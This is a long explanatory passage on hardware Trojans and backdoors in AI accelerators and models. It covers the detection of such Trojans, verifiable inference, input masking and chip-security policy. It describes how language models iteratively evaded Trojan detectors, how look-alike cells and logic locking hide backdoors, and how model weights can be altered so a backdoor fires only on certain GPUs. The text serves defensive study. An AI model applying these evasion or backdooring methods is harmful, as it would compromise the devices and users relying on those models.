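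In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors against an attacker that adapts. Language models inserted Trojans into four designs, including an encryption core and a processor, and a detector examined each result. If it found the Trojan, the models received its confidence scores and tried again, up to four times. The Trojans evaded modern detectors in up to 68.75% of cases. An improved detector raised the detection rate on the hardest examples from 0% to 60%. These detectors analyse a graph of how data flow through the circuit, so the result doesn't directly apply to tools that read the code as text, though an attacker could put such a tool into the same loop.

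Faruque and colleagues tried the simpler disguise of altering the code around the Trojans. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its perfect detection score, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did somewhat worse. All three became less accurate at locating the trigger and payload.

### Measuring power and timing

Extra gates consume power, and a gate attached to an existing wire slows the signal slightly. Testers can look for both effects by comparing a suspect chip with clean ones. But normal variation between chips can hide a small Trojan. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), side-channel measurements can typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the original design.

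By this rule of thumb, HAMLOCK's smaller circuit would be detectable in some accelerators but not in others. Its area is about 1/1,300 that of the VGG-16 accelerator and 1/40,000 that of the ResNet-18 accelerator. In a finished product, the accelerator is usually on the same chip as processors and memory, so the Trojan takes up an even smaller fraction of the chip's area.

A Trojan can also consist of a single added cell. In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues put one into a processor and had the chip manufactured, making this one of the few Trojan attacks demonstrated in custom silicon. The cell contains a capacitor that collects a little charge every time a nearby wire switches. In normal use the charge leaks away. If the attacker's program makes the wire switch rapidly, the capacitor fills up and the cell changes a bit that gives the program full privileges.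 Ordinary test programs didn't set it off on the finished chip.

A2 is difficult to find with digital simulation, which represents each wire as 0 or 1 and can't represent a partly charged capacitor. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker works at the foundry. A designer who delivers a finished layout could also use this attack, but one who delivers source code couldn't, because the code describes only digital logic. Their chip was an ordinary processor, not an AI accelerator.

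### Comparing a chip with its layout

The best trial of imaging used chips without Trojans. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations. The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so one of them secretly changed the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. This was a fair substitute because comparing images of a chip with its layout files shows the same mismatch whichever of the two was changed.

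The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made blocks of logic that engineers combine to make a chip. The red team created ten differences at random positions in each layout. Four looked like logic cells added in places meant for empty filler, and six looked like one logic cell swapped for another. The blue team ground and etched away the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then compared every cell with the layout.

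| Generation | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, along with 517 false alarms, or about 14 for every real change found. A person can look at 554 pictures in a day or two, but not at 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused some of the problems, and a clean room would reduce these.

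However, the team photographed only small areas. Slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 20 months to photograph a data-centre chip of 400 square millimetres. An inspector could save time by photographing only the accelerator or the part that handles logits, but would miss any Trojan elsewhere.

### Cells that look the same

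A real attacker wouldn't choose replacement cells at random. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same pictures to find cells an attacker could swap without changing the microscope image. They compared the positions of the vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. For three of the four generations, they found at least one pair of cells with identical dots but different functions. The 28 nm library had five such pairs. In most pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. For example, a buffer passes a bit on unchanged, while an inverter flips it.

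To demonstrate the danger, the team designed a processor in 28 nm technology and replaced two cells, without adding any wires. The processor then treated every program as having the highest privileges. The team didn't manufacture the chip, and a functional test that tried a forbidden operation would immediately reveal the change. A Trojan that waits for a trigger would require replacing many more cells.

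The same dots also improved detection. Dorschel and colleagues' method found all six replaced cells in the 28 nm chip, with 91 false alarms for replaced cells instead of 343. On the 65 nm images, however, it misclassified bright specks as vias and produced more than 5,000 false alarms. The researchers recommend that designers avoid the cells in look-alike pairs, which increased the area of a 28 nm test design by only 0.013%.

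A foundry can alter a transistor without changing the shapes on the chip, for example by changing its doping, the small amounts of added chemicals that determine how it conducts. Dorschel and colleagues note that special microscope techniques can make doping visible, but expect them to be costly and difficult to use on an entire chip.

### The golden-reference problem

Imaging works against a dishonest foundry, but a dishonest designer's Trojan is already in the layout, so the software would report a match. Dorschel and colleagues say that they assume a clean original and exclude malicious IP blocks, corrupt design tools and dishonest employees at the design house. Power measurements have the same problem. A tester might destroy a few chips to confirm that they match the layout and use the rest as clean examples, but all the chips would contain the Trojan.

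*COVERT* likewise points out that most existing detection methods don't apply to ready-made chips, because the buyer can't see inside them and has no golden reference. The buyer of an accelerator can use a trusted copy of the AI model as a substitute and compare answers with it, before purchase or during use. But this can't expose a circuit that copies prompts without changing the answers.

An inspector without a trustworthy layout can still use images to reconstruct the circuit. This requires images of the wiring layers as well as the cells, and the 2015 paper on countermeasures cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer cost 16 times as much as those of a metal layer. The inspector then has a netlist of perhaps a million unnamed cells and must work out what each part is for. Look-alike cells make this harder, since mistaking an inverter for a buffer reverses the meaning of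 a signal.

A customer with enough bargaining power could demand the source code instead. Inspecting that code helps only if the chip was built from it, so the customer would have to compile the code independently, check that the layout matches the result, and compare the layout with images of a sample chip. Imaging then helps against a dishonest designer too, because it connects the finished chip to code that someone has read.

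### A backdoor in the lock

Logic locking is meant to protect a design from the foundry. The designer adds circuitry that makes the chip work correctly only with a secret key, and loads the key after manufacture. A foundry that secretly makes extra chips can't sell them as working products because it doesn't know the key.

An attacker can buy a working chip and use its outputs to rule out wrong keys. Many locking schemes slow this down by making each wrong key give incorrect outputs for only a few inputs. In the extreme case, each test rules out about one key, so a 64-bit key could take up to 2<sup>64</sup> tests. The drawback is that a chip with a wrong key works almost perfectly, which is how someone planting a backdoor would want the chip to behave.

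*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) describes an attack that uses this weakness. The locked circuit computes one neuron. A wrong key causes a large error when the neuron's value falls within a narrow range, which depends on the key. The foundry looks for a key that causes the error when the neuron reacts to one class of images, such as one person's face. It finds this key by training it like a weight while keeping the real weights fixed.

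The researchers simulated the attack on three image classifiers. In the largest, ResNeXt29, accuracy on the chosen class fell by 74 percentage points on average, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 1.7. But the attacker had little control over the wrong answer, because the key determines when an error occurs and not how large it is. When the researchers tried to steer images towards a particular class in another network, that class's share rose by less than three points at best.

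Overall accuracy on ten equally common classes would drop by about nine points, so a buyer who tested the chip would probably notice. The researchers concede that the attack isn't very stealthy and expect the foundry to sell such chips on the grey market, where buyers may test less. Comparing the chip with its layout wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the foundry built exactly the circuit the designer ordered and only the key is wrong. A dishonest designer could do more, since they choose the locking circuit as well as the key, but the study didn't test that case.

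## Checking and hiding computations on untrusted hardware

Testing before use may never trigger a Trojan. A device maker can instead assume that the accelerator is malicious and organise the computation so that a Trojan can do little harm. The device then has to protect correctness, by detecting wrong results from the accelerator, and secrecy, by hiding the user's data and the model's weights from the accelerator's circuits. A method that provides one of these protections often doesn't provide the other.

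Most of these methods rely on a trusted processor next to the accelerator, ideally from a different supplier. That processor could run the whole model itself, though much more slowly, so a method is worth using only if it is clearly faster than doing that.

### Freivalds' check

An accelerator spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds described a way to check such a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose the accelerator receives two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and returns *C* as their product. The trusted processor picks a list *r* of *n* random numbers, each 0 or 1, and tests whether

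$$A(Br) = Cr$$

If *C* is correct, the two sides are always equal. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *C* − *AB* has at least one entry that isn't zero, say $d_{ij}$ in row *i* and column *j*. The test passes only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, including the one in row *i*:

$$(Dr)_i = d_{ij}r_j + \sum_{k \neq j} d_{ik}r_k = 0$$

Whatever the sum over the other columns is, at most one of the two possible values of $r_j$ makes the total zero. A wrong *C* therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If the processor picks new random numbers for each round, the probability that a wrong *C* passes 20 rounds is at most about one in a million.

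A small example shows the check at work:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&8\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&5\\10&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The accelerator has returned a 5 instead of a 4. With *r* = (0, 1), the left side of the test is (4, 8) and the right side is (5, 8), so the processor detects the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both sides are (4, 10), so the test misses it. The test detects this error for two of the four possible lists *r*.

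The check takes much less computation than the full product because the processor only multiplies matrices by vectors. It multiplies *B* by *r*, *A* by the result, and *C* by *r*, which takes 3*n*² multiplications instead of *n*³. For *n* = 4,096, one check takes about 5.0 × 10<sup>7</sup> multiplications, and the full product takes about 6.9 × 10<sup>10</sup>, or 1,365 times as many. Twenty rounds take about 1.5% as many multiplications as the full product.

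The processor has to keep *r* secret until the accelerator has delivered *C*. If a Trojan could read *r* = (1, 1) beforehand, it could add 1 to one entry in a row and subtract 1 from the entry beside it, and the test would always pass. Danduri and Machiry found that many accelerators can read far more memory than they need, so the device has to store *r* where the accelerator can't read it.

### Slalom

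In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) used this check to run image classifiers on an untrusted graphics card. They paired the card with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, provided the processor itself can be trusted. The graphics card multiplied the matrices. After every layer, the protected code checked the product and computed the activation function, which accounts for only about 1.5% of the work in the classifier VGG-16.

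For a single input, a layer multiplies a list of activations *x* by a weight matrix *W*. The plain check saves nothing here, because computing *Wr* takes as many multiplications as the layer itself. But the weights stay the same from one inference to the next. The trusted side can therefore pick a secret list *s*, compute $\tilde{s} = Ws$ once, and from then on test each claimed output *y* with

$$y \cdot s = x \cdot \tilde{s}$$

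For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The trusted side can reuse *s* because it never sends *s* to the graphics card. Language models could benefit too, since they generate text one token at a time and so multiply lists by matrices. But they also multiply activations by one another, and the trusted side can't prepare for those products from the weights alone.

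Tramèr and Boneh converted all values to integers so that a correct result would match exactly. They checked each layer twice, with random numbers from a range of about a million values. For a 50-layer network, the chance that a wrong result from the graphics card would go undetected was less than one in 22 billion. The system processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as the trusted environment did alone. By their estimates, though, it reached at most about 40% of the speed of an unprotected graphics card. Both comparisons date from 2018, so the ratios may differ on current hardware.

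Slalom's check would expose most of the attacks described earlier. If a Trojan swaps weights on their way to the multipliers, as in the attack on the DPU, the outputs no longer match $\tilde{s}$, which the trusted side computed from the genuine weights. If the Trojan raises a logit, the last layer's check fails. After a failed check, the device can recompute the layer slowly or stop, so a Trojan can still slow the device down or disable it.

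The main drawback for a small device is the amount of data the two sides exchange, which is more than 50 megabytes per image for VGG-16. A camera that delivers 30 images per second would need to transfer about 1.5 gigabytes per second. Accelerators save energy partly by keeping intermediate results on the chip, and this method gives up much of that saving.

### SafetyNets and verifiable ASICs

A year earlier, *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) considered a client who sends inputs to an untrusted cloud server. The server proves that it computed the whole network correctly, so the client doesn't need to see each layer's results. The proof relies on the sum-check protocol, which lets a client confirm a huge sum without adding it up.

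For example, the server might claim that the values of the polynomial *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* add up to 6 when *x* and *y* each range over 0 and 1. The server first sends the sum over *y* alone, *h*(*x*) = 2*x* + 2. The client checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 6, picks a random *x*, say 5, and computes *h*(5) = 12. The server must then show in the same way that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 12. At the end, the client computes *g* at one random point.

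A server that claimed 7 would have to send a wrong polynomial at some stage. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so checking at a number chosen randomly from a huge range would almost certainly expose the false claim. With 30 variables instead of two, checking the sum takes 30 rounds instead of adding about a billion terms.

The client needed only 1/8 to 1/80 of the time it would have taken to run the network itself, and the server's extra work was below 5%. But the networks had only three or four layers. The method's proofs cover only addition and multiplication, so Ghodsi and colleagues squared each value between layers instead of using ReLU. A company would have to train its model without ReLU too. The method also hides nothing from the server.

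Verifiable ASICs apply the same idea to chips. Garg's *Inspiring trust in outsourced integrated circuit fabrication* describes pairing a chip from an untrusted foundry with one from a trusted but less advanced foundry. The second chip checks the first one's work, as PACE Today explains. The scheme targets dishonest foundries, but it would also expose a dishonest designer's Trojan if the buyer or another firm designed the checking chip. Unlike imaging, the scheme doesn't need a golden reference.

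The problem is that the proofs take a lot of computation. Tramèr and Boneh report that Wahby and colleagues, who proposed verifiable ASICs in 2016, found the scheme worthwhile only if the trusted foundry's technology was more than two decades behind the untrusted foundry's. With a smaller gap, the trusted chip could do the job more efficiently by itself. That result applies to proofs for arbitrary computations, whereas Freivalds' check takes far less computation but covers only matrix products.

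### What proofs of inference cost now

Newer systems can prove inference by ordinary language models, and many use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing its weights to the person checking. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that a proof takes between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. For two of these systems, there are also published times for inference without a proof. Proving took between 24 and about 1,000 times as long, so an answer that takes one second to compute would take between 24 seconds and about 17 minutes to prove.

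Measurements vary widely. *ZKTorch* (2025) cut the time for GPT-2 to a sixth of an older system's on the same machine. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured several sizes of GPT-2 with 16-bit weights and activations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed the existing system zkLLM on a model with seven billion weights.

| Source | Model | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
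|---|---|---|---|
| *ZKTorch* | GPT-2 | 599 seconds | 12 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 104 seconds | – |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 526 seconds | – |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

The rows aren't directly comparable because, for instance, zkLLM runs on graphics cards and ZKTorch on ordinary processors. Longer texts also take more time. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*'s test of zkLLM on 2,048 tokens, one layer took 47.8 seconds, which implies about 25 minutes for a 32-layer model. Checking can be very fast. *NanoZK* (2026) reports about 22 milliseconds for a 12-layer model.

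Some newer protocols save time by checking only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the party running the model proves that it computed a sample of the layers correctly. The method worked on Llama-2-70B, though in a single run. Sampling is better at catching a dishonest cloud provider who replaces the whole model than a Trojan that alters one layer. If a client checks 8 of 80 layers, an attack on one layer has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. The client would probably catch a Trojan that acted on 50 checked answers, but would probably miss one that acted only once, such as when the model processes an image of a chosen road sign.

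The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has a similar weakness. It takes only 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values and 12 milliseconds for the check, but its proof reveals only the neurons along a path through the network. That path could easily miss a Trojan that changes two or three neurons.

Full proofs make sense for a customer who isn't allowed to see the model's weights. The owner of an untrusted accelerator usually has the weights and can rerun the same input on a trusted processor. Rerunning takes the work of one inference, while proving takes the work of at least 24, so the owner of a phone or a car seems to have little reason to want a proof.

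### Running the model on two chips

A simpler approach is to run the model on accelerators from two designers and compare the answers. If the designers don't cooperate, their Trojans are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer at the same time. This works even for triggers that no tester would think of, but it takes about twice the chip area and energy.

The two designs also have to be independent, but accelerators from different firms may contain the same licensed interconnect or depend on the same compiler. A backdoor in the model itself would affect both chips equally, so comparing their outputs wouldn't detect it. When the chips disagree, the comparison also doesn't reveal which one is wrong. A car whose chips disagree about a stop sign can slow down, but settling the disagreement by majority vote requires a third chip. A second chip also increases the risk of leaking the user's data,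 because another designer's circuits now handle it.

Even chips that haven't been tampered with can give different results for the same computation. Computers usually round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the second addition gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips with different numbers of multipliers group their additions differently.

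*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund et al., 2026) gives an example of a calculation whose correct answer is 1. NVIDIA's A100 computes about 0.99999994 and its H100 about 0.99999905. A buyer who compared results from different chips and required them to be identical would get constant false alarms, so the comparison has to allow small differences.

This is a smaller problem for accelerators that compute with 8-bit integers. Integer addition is exact unless it overflows, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. Two such chips can produce identical outputs if they also use the same rule for rounding results back to 8 bits and the same tables for activation functions. Firms would have to agree on these details in advance.

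### Models that exploit rounding differences

Small differences between chips rarely change a model's answer, but Möller and colleagues show that an attacker can make them do so by altering only the model, without tampering with any chip. The attacker picks an image and adjusts the weights until the model's two highest logits for it are almost equal. Then the attacker tries small variations, such as reordering weights or flipping a few of their bits, until two chips give different answers. The victim might test the model on one type of graphics card and use another in the finished product.

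The team tested the attack on three image classifiers and five NVIDIA set-ups, one of which was an A100 divided into virtual cards. With 32-bit numbers, it succeeded about 94% of the time or more for every pair of set-ups that rounded differently. It failed only for one classifier on the two versions of the A100, which computed exactly the same values. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

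The attacker could also make one chosen type of card give the wrong answer while all the others stayed correct. This worked in 64% to 99% of attempts, depending on the card and the classifier. But each backdoor affects only images chosen in advance. Success rates stayed above 50% for up to four images per model, and the attack became ineffective with more.

The best defence was to train the model slightly further on clean data. After a single training step, 6% of the backdoors still worked in one classifier and fewer than 1% in the other two. Computing with lower precision left 10% to 25% of them working. Changing the number of images per batch stopped some backdoors completely and had no effect on others.

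With such a model, a device that compares the labels from two accelerators raises an alarm even though neither chip contains a Trojan, and investigators may suspect the wrong supplier. If the device instead compares logits and allows for rounding, it may accept two sets of scores that lead to different labels. A malicious designer who could also alter the model might exploit that allowance. When the model's top two logits for an image are nearly equal, a Trojan could switch the label with a change small enough to look like rounding. Möller and colleagues didn't test altered chips, so this combined attack remains speculative.

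### Masking the inputs

None of these checks prevents a hidden circuit from copying a prompt. One way to protect the data is to add random numbers before the accelerator receives them. In the private version of Slalom, the trusted side adds a random list *m* to the activations *x*. Because the layer only multiplies and adds, the trusted side can remove the effect afterwards:

$$(x + m)W - mW = xW$$

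All calculations use remainders after division by a prime number. With the prime 101, an activation of 5, a mask of 60 and a weight of 3, the accelerator receives 5 + 60 = 65, multiplies it by 3 to get 195, and returns the remainder, 94. The mask contributes 3 × 60 = 180, which has a remainder of 79. The trusted side subtracts 79 from 94 to get 15, the correct product. The accelerator's circuits only process the masked value, 65, which is equally likely for every possible activation.

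The methods for reconstructing prompts from activations would fail on masked data. Masking also disables triggers that depend on a particular value or a strongly reacting neuron, because the accelerator no longer handles the real values. A Trojan triggered by counting inferences would still work. If it added 255 to a masked logit, the extra 255 would remain after the trusted side removed the mask, so the device still needs Freivalds' check.

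The trusted side must use each mask only once, because an attacker could subtract two inputs masked the same way and obtain the difference between the real inputs. For every new mask, the trusted side also has to compute *mW*, which takes as much work as the layer itself. It can do this work in advance, while the device is idle. Tramèr and Boneh therefore recommend the method for data that arrive irregularly. It is less suitable for a camera that runs all day, which has no idle time. Excluding this preparation, the version that both hid inputs and checked results was 4 to 11 times as fast as the trusted environment alone. The method doesn't hide the weights from the accelerator.

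### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption needs no trusted processor during the computation. The user encrypts the input, the accelerator computes on the encrypted numbers, and only the user can decrypt the answer. The intermediate values stay encrypted too, so a Trojan could copy everything without learning the input, though it could still corrupt the result.

Computing on encrypted data this way is slow. An encrypted number is typically a long polynomial with large coefficients, and Cammarota, Schunter and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy AI Inference Systems* (2020) that ordinary chips aren't built for such data. A small accelerator with 8-bit multipliers would be especially unsuitable. Tramèr and Boneh estimated in 2018 that Gazelle, a system based partly on this kind of encryption, had at most 1/1,000 of the throughput of a trusted execution environment. By their figures,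 that made it at least 50,000 times slower than an unprotected graphics card.

Methods have improved since then, so the old figure probably overstates today's gap. But *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) still describes homomorphic encryption as often too slow for language models that must answer quickly. That rules it out for most devices that need an accelerator, though it may suit a medical analysis that can run overnight.

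### Schemes that reuse their noise

Several recent systems try to make masking fast enough for language models. They run a small part of the model in a trusted execution environment and leave the large matrix products to an untrusted graphics card. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights and keeps the correct order secret, so a copied model is useless. Soter and TSQP mix the real data with test questions whose answers the trusted environment already knows.

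All three save time by reusing secret material. The trusted side stores a small set of noise lists and their effects, then mixes them in random proportions for each request instead of generating fresh noise. The test questions are also mixtures, and Soter makes each of them from ten stored questions.

Saini and colleagues show that this undermines the protection. All mixtures of two arrows lie in one plane, however random the proportions are. Similarly, all mixtures of ten lists lie in a ten-dimensional part of a space with thousands of dimensions. An observer who collects enough data can identify that part and then distinguish the noise or the test questions from the real data. With TransLinkGuard, the observer can recover the secret order and the weights. With Soter and TSQP, they can answer the test questions correctly and falsify all other results.

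Recovering the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B took about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also scaled to models with 405 billion weights. A designer who wanted the model could buy the product and do these calculations on an ordinary computer.

Slalom avoids this flaw because it uses each mask only once. It reuses the secret list for its check, but it never sends that list to the graphics card, whereas Soter has to send its test questions. However, Slalom needs a new set of precomputed values for every inference, which the faster systems were designed to avoid.

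### Secure accelerators trust their designer

Cammarota and colleagues note that inputs, intermediate values and outputs are all unencrypted inside a trusted execution environment. Extending that environment to include the accelerator therefore protects the data from outsiders, but not from the firm that designed the circuit.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes such an accelerator. The accelerator encrypts everything it writes to main memory and accepts no command that would output secrets unencrypted, so the secrets stay protected even if the device's own processor is malicious. An FPGA prototype that protected secrecy but not correctness ran at most 3.1% slower than the unprotected design. The full design can also sign each answer together with hashes of the input, the weights and the commands.

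Their threat model requires a "trusted manufacturer" to design and make the accelerator and to install its private key. If the designer is malicious, the signature offers little assurance. It confirms which weights entered the chip and which commands it received, but a Trojan can change the arithmetic and the chip will still sign the result. The encryption could even help a thief, because the owner can no longer read what the accelerator writes to memory and might not notice an extra copy of a prompt.

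Later designs also assume that the chip itself can be trusted. In *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) reduce the overhead of encrypting and checking memory. They assume that everything on the chip is secure and treat everything outside it as hostile, which they describe as consistent with earlier work such as MGX and TNPU. These designs help against an intruder who changes weights in main memory, as Eclypsium did, but they don't address a malicious designer and aren't presented as doing so.

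### Tamper-resistant packaging

The same is true of packaging that detects physical attacks. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD's planned Versal TR chips have a second piece of silicon with sensors bonded to the back of the main one, and the chip won't start if someone removes this second piece. This protects against attackers who shine infrared light or a laser through the back of a chip to watch or disturb its transistors. AMD stresses that "tamper-resistant" doesn't mean "tamper-proof", and it won't supply samples until the second half of 2027.

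The sensors detect tampering, so they would miss a Trojan that the designer had already put inside the package. The shield may also hinder an honest inspector. TechRadar mentions researchers who reconstructed complete netlists from older AMD chips by optical probing, and a buyer looking for a Trojan would want to do something similar. The buyer can still grind down a chip and photograph it, since that chip doesn't have to work afterwards.

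### Hiding part of the design in reconfigurable logic

Das and colleagues are among the few who don't assume that the base chip is trustworthy. They propose adding a small FPGA to a language-model accelerator. The device maker leaves critical logic, such as the quantisation units, out of the fixed circuit and loads it into the FPGA after manufacture. The foundry then can't see what the finished chip does, which makes it harder to choose where to put a Trojan.

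This helps less against the accelerator's designer, who usually writes the critical logic and knows what it does. The device maker would have to write that logic itself or hire another firm to do it. Even then, the memory, the load engine and the multipliers would remain in the fixed circuit, where the designer could still copy data or swap weights. The proposal also assumes that the FPGA is trustworthy, although device makers usually license it from an outside vendor too. Das and colleagues rate the security and cost of their ideas only as low, medium or high and report no measurements.

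The FPGA might be more useful for checking the accelerator while it runs. Das and colleagues suggest monitors for voltage, timing and control signals, which might catch deliberate faults but would miss a Trojan that computes a wrong logit at normal speed. Freivalds' check could catch that error, and its short multiplications might fit into a small FPGA. But the wires to the FPGA would be part of the base chip, so a Trojan could send correct values to the monitor and altered ones to the rest of the device. To prevent this, the device would have to use only values that the monitor has checked and passed on.

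## Government and industry rules on trust in AI chips

A device maker that can't inspect an accelerator has to decide whom to trust, and governments increasingly make part of that decision. Some measures aim to stop suppliers from tampering with chips. Others address where chips are made or whether a foreign supplier could cut off deliveries, and even a law that solves both of those problems may not stop a domestic design house from inserting a Trojan.

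| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Malicious design | Place of manufacture | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accreditation of trusted suppliers | In force for custom military chips | Partly, by vetting design firms | Yes | Partly |
| Section 5949 (US procurement ban) | Law; the ban starts in December 2027 | Only for listed firms | Only for listed firms | Partly |
| US CHIPS and Science Act | In force | No | Yes | Yes |
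| EU Chips Act | In force | No | Yes | Yes |
| China's limits on foreign AI chips | In effect, but informal and changing | A stated reason, with no published test | No | Yes |
| Chip Security Act (US) | Not yet law | No | No | No |

The Chip Security Act has a "no" in every column because it concerns where a chip goes after its sale.

### Accredited suppliers for the US military

The Pentagon has run a trusted-supplier programme since the early 2000s, at first with a single IBM factory. One of its agencies, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, now accredits firms for separate steps, including design, manufacture, packaging and testing. Pentagon policy requires that chips in its more sensitive systems come from accredited suppliers if they are custom-made for military use.

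Of all these measures, accreditation comes closest to dealing with a dishonest designer, because a design house has to vet its staff and control access to its files. But accreditors examine the firm rather than each circuit, so a vetted engineer could still add a Trojan, and an accredited design house may build in a licensed core from an unvetted vendor. The US National Security Agency has addressed the risk from third-party cores in military FPGAs with guidance on reviewing them.

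The programme also covers only a small part of the market. The Pentagon buys perhaps 1% of the world's chips, and it buys many of those off the shelf, so most AI accelerators come from firms with no reason to seek accreditation.

### The procurement ban in section 5949

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 defence authorisation act bans US federal agencies from buying products that contain certain Chinese chips. According to the National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* (2026), the section names the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban applies to anything these firms designed, produced or provided. The US government can add other firms with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

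For critical systems, agencies also may not buy certain products that work with a product containing a banned chip, even if they don't contain one themselves. An example is a ground control station for a drone, if the drone contains a banned chip.

Hardware backdoors are an official reason for the ban. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposed federal purchasing rule, warns that hostile actors could insert them during production, and that such risks become much harder to find once a chip is part of a larger product. But the rule would not require anyone to examine a chip. Suppliers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where their chips come from, which can include searching manufacturers' websites, and then certify the result. If they later discovered a banned chip, they would have 72 hours to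 report it.

The ban would therefore allow an accelerator with a Trojan inserted by a Californian design house if TSMC made it, but block a chip without one if SMIC made it. The ban does make sense as a precaution against a government that might pressure companies under its control to plant Trojans. However, none of the three companies it names mainly designs AI accelerators.

Even this protection will take effect slowly. Agencies can keep equipment they already own, and commercial products without an alternative source are exempt until December 2028. The regulations were due in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Releases Rulemaking On Prohibitions For Semiconductors* (2024). The FAR Council published its proposal in February 2026 and took comments until 20 April, but it appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

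### Subsidies for factories at home

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides about $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories in the United States. Companies that accept the money may not substantially expand advanced production in China for ten years. The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, aims to raise the EU's share of world production to 20% by 2030. In 2025, the European Court of Auditors cited a forecast of only 11.7%.

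A domestic factory makes it easier to guard against tampering during production, and it keeps running if a war or an embargo stops imports. But the factory builds whatever circuit is in the customer's files, including any Trojan the designer put there. The European act also funds design tools for smaller firms. In time, this could give buyers more designers to choose from, though it wouldn't help them identify the honest ones.

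### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to meet US export limits. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the chip, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. In July, the company said sales would resume. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit documents, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

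As evidence, the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Lawmakers had made such calls, but they were proposing a future requirement. The claim about shutdown would be serious if true, but the regulator named no experts and published no circuit, command or test result to support it.

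Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and planned to hold spare keys to. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed.

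Nvidia offered no independent examination of the H20 either. Any company would struggle to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence against Nvidia. The company also had a strong commercial reason to be honest, since a confirmed backdoor would drive away customers in every country. Its denial is plausible, but the public evidence confirms neither the denial nor the accusation.

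The claim about tracking may have some basis. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically, and that a location check using this feature worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H20. Someone could therefore build a location check from functions Nvidia's chips already have. This doesn't show that the H20 secretly reports its position, still less that someone could switch it off from abroad.

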